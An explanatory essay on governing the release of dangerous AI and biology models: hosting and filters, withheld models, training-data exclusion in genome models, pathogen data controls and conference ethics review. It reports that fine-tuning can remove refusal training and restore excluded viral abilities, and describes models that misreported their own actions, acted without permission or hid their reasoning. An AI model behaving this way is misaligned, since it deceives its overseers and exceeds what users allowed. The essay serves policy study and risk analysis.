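Filters then examine each request, and sometimes the answer, and can block the request or pass it to a weaker model. The developer also keeps records, because some attacks show up only across many requests that each look harmless. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days for this purpose, even for business customers. If the developer finds misuse, it can close the account. The developer can also withdraw the model from everyone, as Anthropic did within hours in June 2026 when the US government imposed export controls.

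Access restrictions can fail at every step. Applicants can lie, jailbreaks can get past filters, and thieves can steal the weights. Someone can also copy part of a model's ability without the weights by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation.

But these measures at least give the developer several chances to stop an attacker, which it loses once the weights are public. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that people who run a model themselves can leave out its filter, because the filter is a separate program. Users can also undo the model's training to refuse by training it a little further, which is known as fine-tuning. When OpenAI postponed an open-weight model for more safety tests in 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "once weights are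 out, they can't be pulled back", according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*.

### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters. Meta gave the weights to researchers who applied, for non-commercial use only. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the online forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it could do nothing about copies people had already downloaded.

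Within weeks, a hobbyist had written a program that ran LLaMA on a laptop, and Stanford researchers had taught the smallest version to follow instructions for less than $600. The Stanford team trained it partly on answers from an OpenAI model, which made their project an early example of cheap distillation.

Meta had vetted researchers but let them download the model's weights, so each approval created another copy that could leak. Hosting a model avoids handing out copies, although the developer still has to protect its own. In July 2023, Meta let almost anyone download the weights of the next version, Llama 2, and allowed most businesses to use it, rather than moving to hosting.

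### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and safety tests, for Claude Mythos Preview. It was the company's first system card for a model it had decided not to release. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), early signs during training suggested that the model would be unusually capable. Before letting staff use it widely, Anthropic spent 24 hours testing whether it might damage the company's internal systems. Staff began using it on 24 February.

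Anthropic's tests showed that Mythos Preview could, without human help, find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write working exploits for them. Anthropic therefore gave the model only to partners that maintain important software, under terms that limited its use to cybersecurity. Willison (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that the partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, and that Anthropic set aside $100 million in free use of the model. Anthropic wanted defenders to be able to repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic and its partners soon found flaws much faster than volunteer maintainers could fix them, so defenders could use only part of this head start.

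Anthropic's written rules for dangerous models, its Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require the company to withhold Mythos Preview. The system card states this in a footnote and concludes that catastrophic risks remained low overall. Anthropic had written the policy around a few extreme dangers, such as new biological weapons, and it did not cover the company's concerns about the model's hacking ability. Anthropic could still act on those concerns by using its own judgement. But a company that withholds a model voluntarily can also release it whenever it likes, and nobody can hold a less cautious competitor to the same decision.

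Anthropic published the system card anyway, which warned governments and software makers about what was coming but also showed rivals and attackers what an AI model could now do. Anthropic presumably accepted that risk because other developers were close behind and defenders had more to gain from a warning.

### Danger or marketing

OpenAI's critics accused it of seeking publicity with GPT-2, and Anthropic faced the same suspicion in 2026. The programmer Simon Willison wrote on the day of Anthropic's announcement that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", but he thought the company's caution was probably justified this time.

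Anthropic's main evidence was an experiment in which its models tried to turn flaws in Firefox into working exploits. Claude Opus 4.6, its previous best model, had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic ran this test itself, but outsiders could check some of its other results. Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini had described a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that let anyone crash a server remotely. Willison found the fix in the project's public records and saw that the surrounding code was that old.

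Willison also quoted maintainers of Linux and of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, who said that AI-written reports of flaws had recently gone from mostly worthless to often very good. Few of these reports can have come from Mythos Preview, because hardly anyone outside Anthropic could use it yet. They show that AI in general had become better at finding flaws, which makes Anthropic's description of Mythos Preview easier to believe.

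In 2019 OpenAI warned about what people might do with GPT-2, a prediction nobody could test in advance. Anthropic's warning was about flaws in real software, which others could confirm one at a time as patches came out. Its claim of danger was therefore well supported, whatever Anthropic gained from the publicity. It is harder to judge whether the company needed to limit the model to a few partners, or whether good filters would have been enough for a wider release in April, when Anthropic thought its filters were not ready.

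### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released an even stronger model in two forms. Fable 5 was available to everyone, but if a classifier flagged a request as related to hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead, and the user was told. Mythos 5 was the same model without the cybersecurity filters, for the organisations that already had Mythos Preview. Anthropic also planned to give selected biologists a version that removed the biology and chemistry filters but not the cybersecurity filters, so that each group would get only the abilities it needed.

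The biology filter was especially broad. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. But in one test, its new models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, although Anthropic had not trained them for this. The skill is useful in gene therapy but might also help someone design a dangerous virus, so Anthropic decided to send most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 until it could make the filter more precise.

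Anthropic reported that the filters affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Most of the people affected were probably doing nothing wrong, because attackers are so rare that even a fairly accurate filter flags mostly harmless requests, as with the detectors for GPT-2's text. The effect also differs greatly between users, since a biologist may get the weaker model most of the time while someone who writes marketing copy may never trigger a filter. Dianne Penn of Anthropic acknowledged in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* that the company was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate scientific and security work would go to the weaker model. Passing requests to Opus 4.8 is less frustrating for users than refusing them, which probably made it easier for Anthropic to set such strict filters.

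Restricting access also disadvantages people outside the vetted groups. Penn could not give a timeline for wider access to Mythos 5. Large technology companies got the strongest tools first. Everyone benefits when these companies repair widely used software, but a small firm or a foreign hospital has nobody to run the model on its own software. A company that chooses who gets access can also favour its customers and friends.

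A government, rather than the company, can choose who gets access to a model. At the Trump administration's request, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to customers whom the US government had cleared (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). Officials may know more than a company about who is dangerous, but they may also have political reasons to admit one customer and refuse another. OpenAI scheduled the general release for 9 July, less than two weeks after it announced the limited one (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*).

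| Announced in 2026 | Model | Who could use it at first |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | Selected partners, for cybersecurity only |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | Everyone, with strict filters |
| 9 June | Claude Mythos 5 | Partners that already had Mythos Preview |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 | Customers cleared by the US government |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | The general public, with stronger protections |
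| 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra | Nobody outside OpenAI |

### Models held back in autumn 2026

In August OpenAI paused work involving a coming model, Astra, because it could not rule out that the model's hacking ability had reached "Critical", according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Delays Next Major AI Model 'Astra' Over Critical Hacking Concerns* (2026). In OpenAI's safety rules, that level is above the "High" of its earlier models. Within a month OpenAI had confirmed that GPT-6 Astra was at the Critical level and released it anyway. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explained that the model could, with the right tools and access, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI had strengthened its protections against such use and considered them good enough for a public release.

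The main problem with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was the model's own behaviour rather than misuse. On 28 September OpenAI announced that it was holding the model back because, in the words of its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, it "didn't quite meet the bar". Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and more prone to pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Vetting users does little about such behaviour, because a model that exceeds its instructions can harm even a well-intentioned user.

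News reports differed on whether OpenAI had delayed the model or abandoned it. The Associated Press reported a delay (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The Journal reported that the company had dropped the release and would work on the safety of later models instead (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*).

Academics quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly approved of the halt. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, said nobody would expect a manufacturer to sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but added that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford wanted independent oversight, so that such decisions would not depend on a company's voluntary process.

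*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, reported that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Its sources were more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the companies. They said that some of these models had been hard or impossible to control in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it. Staff were debating whether to keep future models internal permanently, and even whether to train new ones.

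It is well established that OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, for reasons a named official explained, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic have stronger models than they sell. For instance, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. The other claims depend on people Mills did not name. There are enough of them that the worry is probably widespread, but the report does not identify the models, describe the tests in detail or show what share of employees agree. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic acknowledged that it might slow down or hold models back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage.

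Keeping a model inside the company removes only some of the danger. Mills reports that unreleased models caused some of the year's most serious incidents, including a break-in at Hugging Face, and an Anthropic spokesperson agreed that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Restricting models in this way also means that only the company's own staff can use its most powerful AI, which worries people who fear the concentration of power more than misuse. Companies could keep the models internal but offer outsiders products based on them, for example in science and mathematics. Outsiders would get some of the benefits but would still find it hard to check whether the models were safe.

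### Leaving viruses out of the training data

Evo 2 is a model trained on DNA from a wide range of organisms. It predicts genetic sequences much as a language model predicts text, which helps researchers estimate the effects of mutations and design new sequences. Anyone can download its weights. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that such a model, unlike a chatbot, cannot refuse a dangerous request because it cannot infer what the user intends. Its developers can only control who has access to it or what data it is trained on.

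Evo 2's developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans, other animals, plants and fungi, from its training data, but kept those of viruses that infect bacteria. ESM3-open's developers similarly removed many viral sequences from the training data for their protein model. Both models did noticeably worse on tasks involving the excluded viruses as a result.

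Further training can undo this, however, if the missing data is public. Three studies have tested how well it works.

In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a mid-sized version of Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 harmful human viruses. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on viruses that infect bacteria. They measured perplexity (lower is better) on 12 human viruses that neither copy had seen. The median was 3.83 for the original model, 3.73 for the comparison copy and 3.55 for the copy trained on human viruses. With only 12 viruses, the difference between the two fine-tuned copies was not statistically significant.

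In the second test, which was closer to a real danger, Black and colleagues had each version predict which mutations would help the virus that causes COVID-19 escape the immune system, although none had trained on that virus. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the copy trained on human viruses scored 0.59 and the others did no better than guessing. An existing specialised tool scored 0.8. Fine-tuning had restored some of the ability, but an attacker would have done better using the existing tool for this task.

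Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that further training can restore abilities lost by removing viral data, but how well it does so depends on how closely related the viruses are. After less than an hour of training on close relatives of an unseen virus species, using one high-end chip, Evo 2 predicted that species about as well as harmless sequences from its original training. When they held out a whole genus, the next larger grouping, much longer training helped only a little in one case and not measurably in another. They also found that simple statistical methods could extract some information about the effects of viral mutations from Evo 2 without retraining it, so removing a category of data does not remove everything a model can work out about it.

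Neither study could measure how much ability the exclusion had removed, because nobody had trained an identical Evo 2 on all the data. Maiwald and colleagues solved this problem by training pairs of protein models from scratch, one with viral proteins and one without, in sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Leaving out the viral proteins hurt performance on viruses and hardly changed it on anything else. The effect grew with model size. Between the smallest and largest models, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of viral mutations rose by 0.196 with the full data but only 0.071 without the viral data. But most of the loss came from one family of viruses, and some other families showed almost none.

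They then fine-tuned the models on the missing proteins. Average performance on viral proteins recovered fully in the two tests they repeated. For the largest model this took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end chip, or at most about $79 at $4 an hour. Almost anyone with the right skills could afford that, but larger models needed more training to recover, so the cost might become an obstacle for models much bigger than these.

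The need for skill may not be much of an obstacle for long either. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that language models can help people remove such safeguards, and concludes that leaving out data slows or deters attackers but does not stop them. However, none of the three studies shows that a retrained model could help someone make a dangerous virus. They measured the models' predictions, and an attacker would still need a laboratory and considerable expertise.

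Black and colleagues left out some details of their method and offered the code only on reasonable request. Maiwald and colleagues withheld their models, data and fine-tuning code, but argued that developers needed to know how weak the safeguard was. Withholding these materials probably provides little protection, since fine-tuning is a standard technique and most of the data is public, but little is lost because the warning is useful without them.

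### Controlling new pathogen data

If developers cannot stop people from retraining an open model, governments might restrict the data needed for retraining. More than 100 researchers endorsed controls on such data after a conference in 2025. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detailed scheme with five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs).

| Level | Data | Main control |
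|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nearly all biological data | None |
| BDL-1 | General data on the genes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with records and download limits |
| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect | Checks on each user's identity |
| BDL-3 | Traits of viruses that infect humans, such as how easily they spread | Approval of each use |
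| BDL-4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known strains | Screening in advance |

The levels rise with how much the data would teach a model about making a virus more dangerous. At the two highest levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment. They would send their programs to a secure computer that holds the data, and staff would check the results before releasing them. OpenSAFELY, a service in England, already works this way with health records. A model trained on the most hazardous data would also have to stay in the secure environment, because anyone who obtained its weights could gain access to the dangerous ability.

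An independent board of experts would write the rules, which would apply to companies as well as government-funded laboratories. Bloomfield and colleagues want clear definitions, guaranteed deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal, because existing committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to reach a decision and sometimes seem arbitrary. Governments would lift the restrictions for a pathogen causing a serious outbreak.

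The scheme would cover only newly created data. This avoids the hopeless task of recalling what is already on the internet, but the retraining in the three studies would still be possible. The benefit would come later, as laboratories produce much more data that links a virus's genes to its behaviour. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, said in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that legitimate researchers should have such data but that nobody should post it where anyone can download it anonymously.

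Controls on data could make it safer to publish models. If attackers cannot get the data they need to retrain a model, developers have less reason to keep its weights private. Maiwald and colleagues found some support for this idea: when they left only some families of viruses out of the training data, the models did worse mainly on those families, so data on other viruses was a poor substitute. But Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict how well a virus will do from genetic sequences alone. If future models can work out dangerous traits from ordinary sequences, restricting the more detailed data will achieve much less.

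### Objections from open science

The proposal's authors expect to restrict only about 1% of biological data, according to The Cognitive Revolution's podcast page *Bioinfohazards*. But that 1% may include some of the most urgently needed data. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post, notes that scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020, and vaccine makers were using early data on the virus before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of the research on how the virus enters cells and escapes antibodies would probably have fallen into the proposal's upper levels.

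The exception for outbreaks is supposed to prevent delays, but in January 2020 nobody knew how serious this outbreak would become. A committee would have had to decide at once, perhaps before its first meeting. The post supports controls in general but calls for an exception that takes effect without long deliberation. The rules could lift restrictions automatically when health authorities report an unfamiliar human infection, and let the board reimpose them later. That would avoid delaying the response to an outbreak, but anything published in the meantime would stay public.

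NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, considers it an open question how much data the controls would have to cover. Narrow rules might leave attackers enough data to do harm, while broad ones would burden many scientists who pose no danger. Countries would also have to agree, since restricting a dataset in one country does little good if another publishes the same measurements.

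Biology developers could also keep their model weights private and host the models themselves, as AI companies do. A January 2026 framework from NTI's biosecurity programme sorts biology tools into four levels of risk and recommends stricter checks on users at each higher level. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), from the same University of Virginia blog, praises the framework but doubts that university laboratories will adopt it. Academic promotion committees have only recently begun to value openly shared software and models, and most would give a scientist little credit for a model that others must apply to use. The laboratory would also have to pay to run the service for years, whereas it could post the weights once on a public website and move on to other work.

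## Review by conferences, journals and preprint servers

A university laboratory may have no safety team to consult about a risky result, so conference or journal reviewers may be the first outsiders to consider the danger. Since 2020, NeurIPS has asked authors about the possible harms of their work. It can reject a paper on ethical grounds but rarely does. Authors have often posted their papers online as preprints before NeurIPS reviewers read them.

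### A risky paper at NeurIPS in 2026

Under the NeurIPS (2026) main-track handbook, authors must complete a checklist on reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and effects on society. They don't need a separate section on harms and can discuss them anywhere in the paper. Answering "no" to some questions is usually not a reason for rejection, and reviewers should reward authors who are open about possible harm.

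Reviewers also judge the paper against the NeurIPS Code of Ethics. Under the code, authors whose model has a high risk of misuse should release it with "necessary safeguards to allow for controlled use", such as a code of conduct that users must accept. Authors who expose a security flaw "should follow the responsible disclosure procedures of the system owners".

This rule works only if the owner has a suitable procedure, and most leading AI companies lack one for jailbreaks. If a company's programme forbids testers to publish without permission, a team that follows the programme's rules might be unable to submit its paper. The code sets no deadline after which authors may publish anyway, whereas Google Project Zero sets one for software vulnerabilities.

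Under the code, authors should also provide enough information for others to reproduce their results. A description of the software can be enough, so the team could keep its attack program private, but leaving out the method would be harder to defend.

Reviewers can flag a paper they suspect of violating the code, as can area chairs, who oversee the reviews of a group of papers. The paper then goes to volunteer ethics reviewers. NeurIPS asked them to take up to five papers each, mostly during two weeks in July. They consider whether the concern is valid, whether the other reviewers missed anything, and whether the authors have done enough to reduce the risk. The authors see the ethics reviewers' comments and can respond.

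Ethics reviewers can only advise the ordinary reviewers and the area chair, who weigh the ethics comments along with everything else. In extreme cases, the program chairs, who run paper selection, can reject a paper on ethical grounds however good its science is. NeurIPS reserves such rejections for gross violations and has invited the affected authors to revise and resubmit.

### From impact statements to a checklist

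NeurIPS first required authors to describe the broader impact of their work, good and bad, in 2020. It also warned in its call for papers, quoted in the online post *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*, that it might reject a paper for ethical reasons regardless of its scientific quality. Reviewers could object to the research itself on ethical grounds, but they could not reject a paper solely because its impact statement was poor.

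In a survey reported in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact* (2020), more than 75% of those who had submitted a paper believed that reviewers had not considered the broader impact statements. Almost 90% thought it was unclear how reviewers would judge them.

Ethics reviewers examined only 13 papers that year, all of which had done well in the technical reviews. The program chairs rejected four and conditionally accepted seven, according to their report, quoted on the blog Computational Complexity (2021). The conditions included discussing the risks more clearly and removing a problematic dataset.

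In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist, according to *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation* (2022). It also began sending every flagged paper to ethics reviewers, even papers likely to be rejected on technical grounds, because the organisers wanted to educate authors rather than police them. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. Eight papers were accepted conditionally, and all eight met the conditions. The program chairs rejected one other paper because its authors could not have made the necessary changes in time. Ethics reviewers looked at about twenty times as many papers as in 2020, but rejections fell from four to one.

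The share of flagged papers has moved up and down since. NeurIPS (2023) reported a fall from 4.4% in 2022 to 3.8%, which the organisers took as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. A year later, NeurIPS (2024) reported a share of 5.5%, or 958 of 17,491 submissions. Authors' attention to ethics probably did not rise and then fall within two years, so the figure may depend as much on how reviewers use the flag as on what authors do.

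Most flags have little to do with misuse by attackers. Of the 395 papers flagged in the main track in 2023, some in several categories, 122 raised concerns about discrimination or bias, 91 about privacy and security, and 63 about research integrity, which includes plagiarism. Only 76 raised concerns about inappropriate applications, the category closest to dual-use research. In the datasets track, the problems often involve consent and privacy. Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022), in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, confirmed ethical problems in 31 dataset papers and considered four serious enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance.

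Some of the common problems that Bengio and colleagues listed in 2021 involved misuse. They included generators of text, faces or voices whose developers had hardly considered disinformation, and papers describing attacks on publicly deployed systems without proper warning to the people responsible for them before publication. The imaginary jailbreak paper could easily be one of these. Ethics reviewers usually just asked authors to discuss the issue, though they sometimes recommended further experiments or limits on who could get the data or code.

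### Whether reviewers notice the risk

An ethics review normally starts only if an ordinary reviewer or area chair flags a problem, and whether that happens depends heavily on who reads the paper. In a 2021 experiment, NeurIPS gave 882 papers to two separate groups of reviewers. The groups flagged 23 and 22 papers, with only three in common. That is more overlap than chance would produce, but a paper flagged by one group had only about a 13% chance of being flagged by the other.

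The ethics reviewers sometimes disagreed with each other too. Among papers with two ethics reviews, both reviewers saw an ethical issue in 39%, neither did in 35%, and they split on the remaining 26%, going by the percentages that Bengio and colleagues report.

Some reviewers used the flag for papers they disliked, for instance because the results were poorly presented. This may partly explain why NeurIPS accepted 16% of flagged papers, compared with about 26% of all papers. Other papers had real problems that nobody flagged. The organisers found some of these late in the process by searching for terms related to surveillance, artificial faces and voices, and datasets that their creators had withdrawn.

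The problem persisted the following year. Luccioni and colleagues found no apparent ethical issue in 103 of the 419 flagged main-track papers, and reviewers gave no reason for more than 112 of the flags.

Flagging the right paper does little good if the ethics reviewer lacks the relevant expertise. Of the 105 ethics reviewers in 2021, 92 knew about discrimination and fairness, which was a concern in 34 papers. Only 34 knew about privacy and security, which was a concern in 51 papers. Someone who can assess whether a hiring algorithm is biased may not know whether a protein model would help an attacker, and the list of specialities did not include biological risks.

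Since 2023, NeurIPS has required main-track reviewers to name at least one area of concern when they flag a paper, which makes it easier to find a suitable ethics reviewer. The number of ethics reviewers grew to 641 by 2025, according to NeurIPS (2025). More volunteers help with the workload, but the conference still needs a few people with rare knowledge of weapons, pathogens or computer security, all within the same few weeks.

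### Rules at three other conferences

Other AI conferences have adopted similar rules. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) adapted its *Research Ethics* guidelines from the NeurIPS code. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) has its own code of ethics and asks every author to acknowledge it. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), whose conferences cover language technology, uses a checklist based largely on the NeurIPS one. ACL Rolling Review, the association's shared system for reviewing papers, describes the checklist.

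| Conference | What authors provide | Who handles concerns | An important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML | A discussion of risks directly associated with the work | Reviewers flag papers by category | Authors need not fully cover speculative misuse of general methods |
| ICLR | Agreement to the code of ethics, and an optional ethics statement | Reviewers raise possible violations, and the conference can refuse a paper at any point | Papers stay public even if their authors withdraw them |
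| ACL | A checklist with a question about risks, including dual use | Reviewers or editors flag papers, and ethics chairs choose which need a full review | Ethics chairs do not judge future uses beyond those the authors discuss |

ICML's limit is reasonable for, say, a mathematician who finds a faster way to train any kind of model and cannot list everything people might do with it. But much of the research that makes AI more dangerous is just as general. The misuses OpenAI feared from GPT-2 might have seemed speculative to a strict reader of the rule.

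Under ACL's limit, describing a possible misuse opens it to ethics review, so authors may avoid that review by not mentioning the misuse. The checklist partly prevents this, because authors who answer "no" to the question about risks must explain why. ACL's *Ethical Review Recommendations* also let ordinary reviewers recommend rejection for ethical reasons without waiting for the ethics committee.

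ACL's experience with flags resembles that of NeurIPS. Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024), in *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, complained that a huge majority of flags came without a reason. They reminded reviewers that a dataset on a sensitive subject such as misinformation doesn't need an ethics review just because someone could misuse it. In ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024), the ethics chairs counted 391 flagged papers, of which only 75 needed a full review. About 20 of those dropped out before the review. For the rest, the committee found major issues in 27, minor issues in 24 and no issues in one, and recommended rejecting four.

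Sorting flags before assigning ethics reviewers spares the volunteers a lot of unnecessary work, but ACL still says it is "sorely lacking" in people to do all the ethics reviewing it would like.

### The Partnership on AI's six recommendations

*Managing the Risks of AI Research*, a 2021 report from the Partnership on AI's project on publication norms, makes six recommendations, two for individual researchers, two for the leaders of research organisations, and two for conferences and journals.

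Researchers should report more about the possible consequences of their work and make it normal to discuss them. Checklists have made this reporting a routine requirement, but it is harder to tell whether the discussion has become normal or good. For 82% of the flagged papers that had two ethics reviews in 2021, at least one reviewer thought the authors had failed to acknowledge the issue, although the other reviewer often disagreed.

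Research leaders should consider consequences earlier in a project and commend researchers who identify harmful ones. Some organisations have begun to review projects earlier. Luccioni and colleagues reported that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford had set up their own ethics reviews, citing the NeurIPS process as an impetus. Commending researchers is harder to write into a procedure. The closest example is the NeurIPS handbook's instruction to reviewers not to punish candour, but a supervisor's goodwill matters more to a young researcher than a reviewer's.

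Conferences and journals should have peer reviewers consider how papers engage with the consequences of the research, and should set up a separate process for judging risk. NeurIPS has done most of this. It asks reviewers whether authors have adequately addressed possible negative effects on society, and a paper with unaddressed ethical issues should not get the highest score. Its ethics review is separate, but still relies on technical reviewers to start it.

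Adopting a recommendation may change little, since people tend to treat mandatory forms as a formality. Most authors surveyed in 2020 thought nobody would consider their impact statements, and a checklist takes even less thought to complete. ACL has tried to make the answers matter. It can reject a paper without review if the authors systematically leave relevant questions unanswered or give misleading answers. Since the 2025 EMNLP conference, it has also published the completed checklist with each accepted paper (ACL Rolling Review, *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*, 2025), so readers can compare what authors promised with what they did.

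Comments from a person seem to have more effect than a form. At NeurIPS 2021, authors replied to 140 of the 452 ethics reviews, and some significantly improved their papers as a result. But this doesn't show whether any revised paper became less useful to an attacker.

### Papers that are already public

Conference review can come too late to keep dangerous details private, however good the forms and reviewers are. NeurIPS and ICLR both allow authors to post preprints before and during review. If a team posted a paper describing a jailbreak on the day it submitted it, attackers could read it weeks before an ethics reviewer did. Rejecting the paper would not remove the preprint.

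ICLR goes further by making submissions public. After the submission deadline, authors can withdraw a paper but cannot delete it, and it stays on the website, listed as withdrawn. If a reviewer then points out a dangerous detail, the team cannot take the paper back. Yet the ICLR code requires researchers to undo or reduce unintended harm as far as possible. NeurIPS is better suited to risky work, because it publishes rejected papers only if their authors ask.

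Late review can still influence anything the authors have not yet released. Authors often give NeurIPS reviewers code in confidence and provide a public link only after acceptance. If the preprint describes an attack but does not include a working program, an ethics reviewer can argue for keeping the program private, although withholding it offers less protection than it used to.

A conference can also use rejection as a penalty. A team that publishes an attack before warning the affected companies has broken the NeurIPS code, whether or not the preprint can be recalled. If NeurIPS regularly rejected such papers, researchers who want to publish there would have a strong reason to warn the companies first. But in 2021 it rejected only one of more than 9,000 main-track submissions on ethical grounds, so few authors can have felt much pressure. The organisers chose to be lenient. Luccioni and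 colleagues argued that the conference should set norms and educate authors about dual use rather than punish them for technically important work. They also pointed out that laws and ethical standards differ between countries, which makes strict rules hard to apply fairly.

### Screening biology preprints

In biology, too, researchers can avoid the stricter checks at journals by posting their work on a preprint server. Between 2017 and 2019, several journals tested a form that asked authors about dual-use risks and had them describe any dual-use oversight of their work in a blank text box. According to *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026), the form had no structured questions about how anyone had assessed the risks, and it relied entirely on authors to report them at the point of publication.

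Sharma and colleagues tested whether software could find potentially dangerous papers on bioRxiv, a large server for biology preprints. They searched the titles and abstracts of 52,713 preprints from 2024 and 2025 for the names of dangerous agents, techniques and policy terms. These terms came from American rules and from a list kept by the Australia Group, a group of countries that coordinates export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. The search returned 2,361 preprints, or 4.5%.

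They then had the language model GPT-4.1 score the 1,000 most recent of these from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, such as whether the research might make a pathogen spread more easily. The model scored each paper three times, with the criteria in a different order each time. They flagged the 232 papers that averaged at least 3 on any criterion. If the other 1,361 were flagged at the same rate, the total would be about 550, or 1% of all the preprints.

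A flagged paper is not necessarily dangerous. The model did not process the full texts, which contain most of the practical details, and no experts checked its scores on a large scale. One flagged preprint studied how bat coronaviruses might spread to other species, a legitimate public health topic. An attacker would also need materials, a laboratory and skills that no abstract can supply. The search may also have missed risky papers that used different words.

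The scores also varied between runs. Sharma and colleagues measured agreement across the three runs on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Researchers commonly require at least 0.80 for firm conclusions and 0.67 for tentative ones. With GPT-4.1, none of the 17 criteria reached 0.80, and only eight reached 0.67. Agreement was lowest, at 0.33 and 0.40, on whether an abstract revealed ways to make an agent or details of how to weaponize it, two of the things a screener would most want to know.

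The choice of model made an even larger difference. The average score across all criteria was 1.16 with GPT-4.1 but only 0.19 with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. A server using gpt-oss-120b with the same threshold would presumably flag far fewer papers. Both averages were still higher than those for randomly chosen papers that the keyword search had not selected, so the method can roughly identify papers about dangerous biology.

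Biosecurity screening of preprints would not work for AI papers without major changes. Its criteria describe pathogens and toxins, so a random sample of 500 preprints from arXiv, where AI researchers post much of their work, scored almost zero. AI has no comparable list of dangerous agents to search for. NeurIPS organisers have searched for terms such as "facial recognition", but a paper on a new jailbreak or a method for removing a model's safeguards might use the same vocabulary as a paper on defending against it.

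For biology, the workload at least looks manageable. About 550 flagged preprints in two years is roughly five a week, few enough for specialists to read in full. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a server could keep summaries of risky work open to everyone and restrict access to the most hazardous methods. The specialists would then have to make weekly judgements of the kind that divided the American biosecurity board over the H5N1 papers, on a server meant to publish research quickly.

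## Decisions by single researchers and agreements across a field

A journal, conference or preprint server can turn a risky paper away, but the authors can take it elsewhere. If several teams have the same dangerous result, the team most optimistic about the effects of publishing it in effect decides for all of them. Scientists have tried to prevent this by agreeing to hold papers back, notably physicists at the start of the Second World War and cryptographers in the 1980s.

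### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the unilateralist's curse, the tendency for a risky act to happen too often when any one of many people can do it alone. In one of its examples, scientists working on a vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference.

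Suppose that n teams could each release a dangerous model, and that each has a probability p of wrongly judging it safe. If the teams judge independently, the chance that at least one releases it is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

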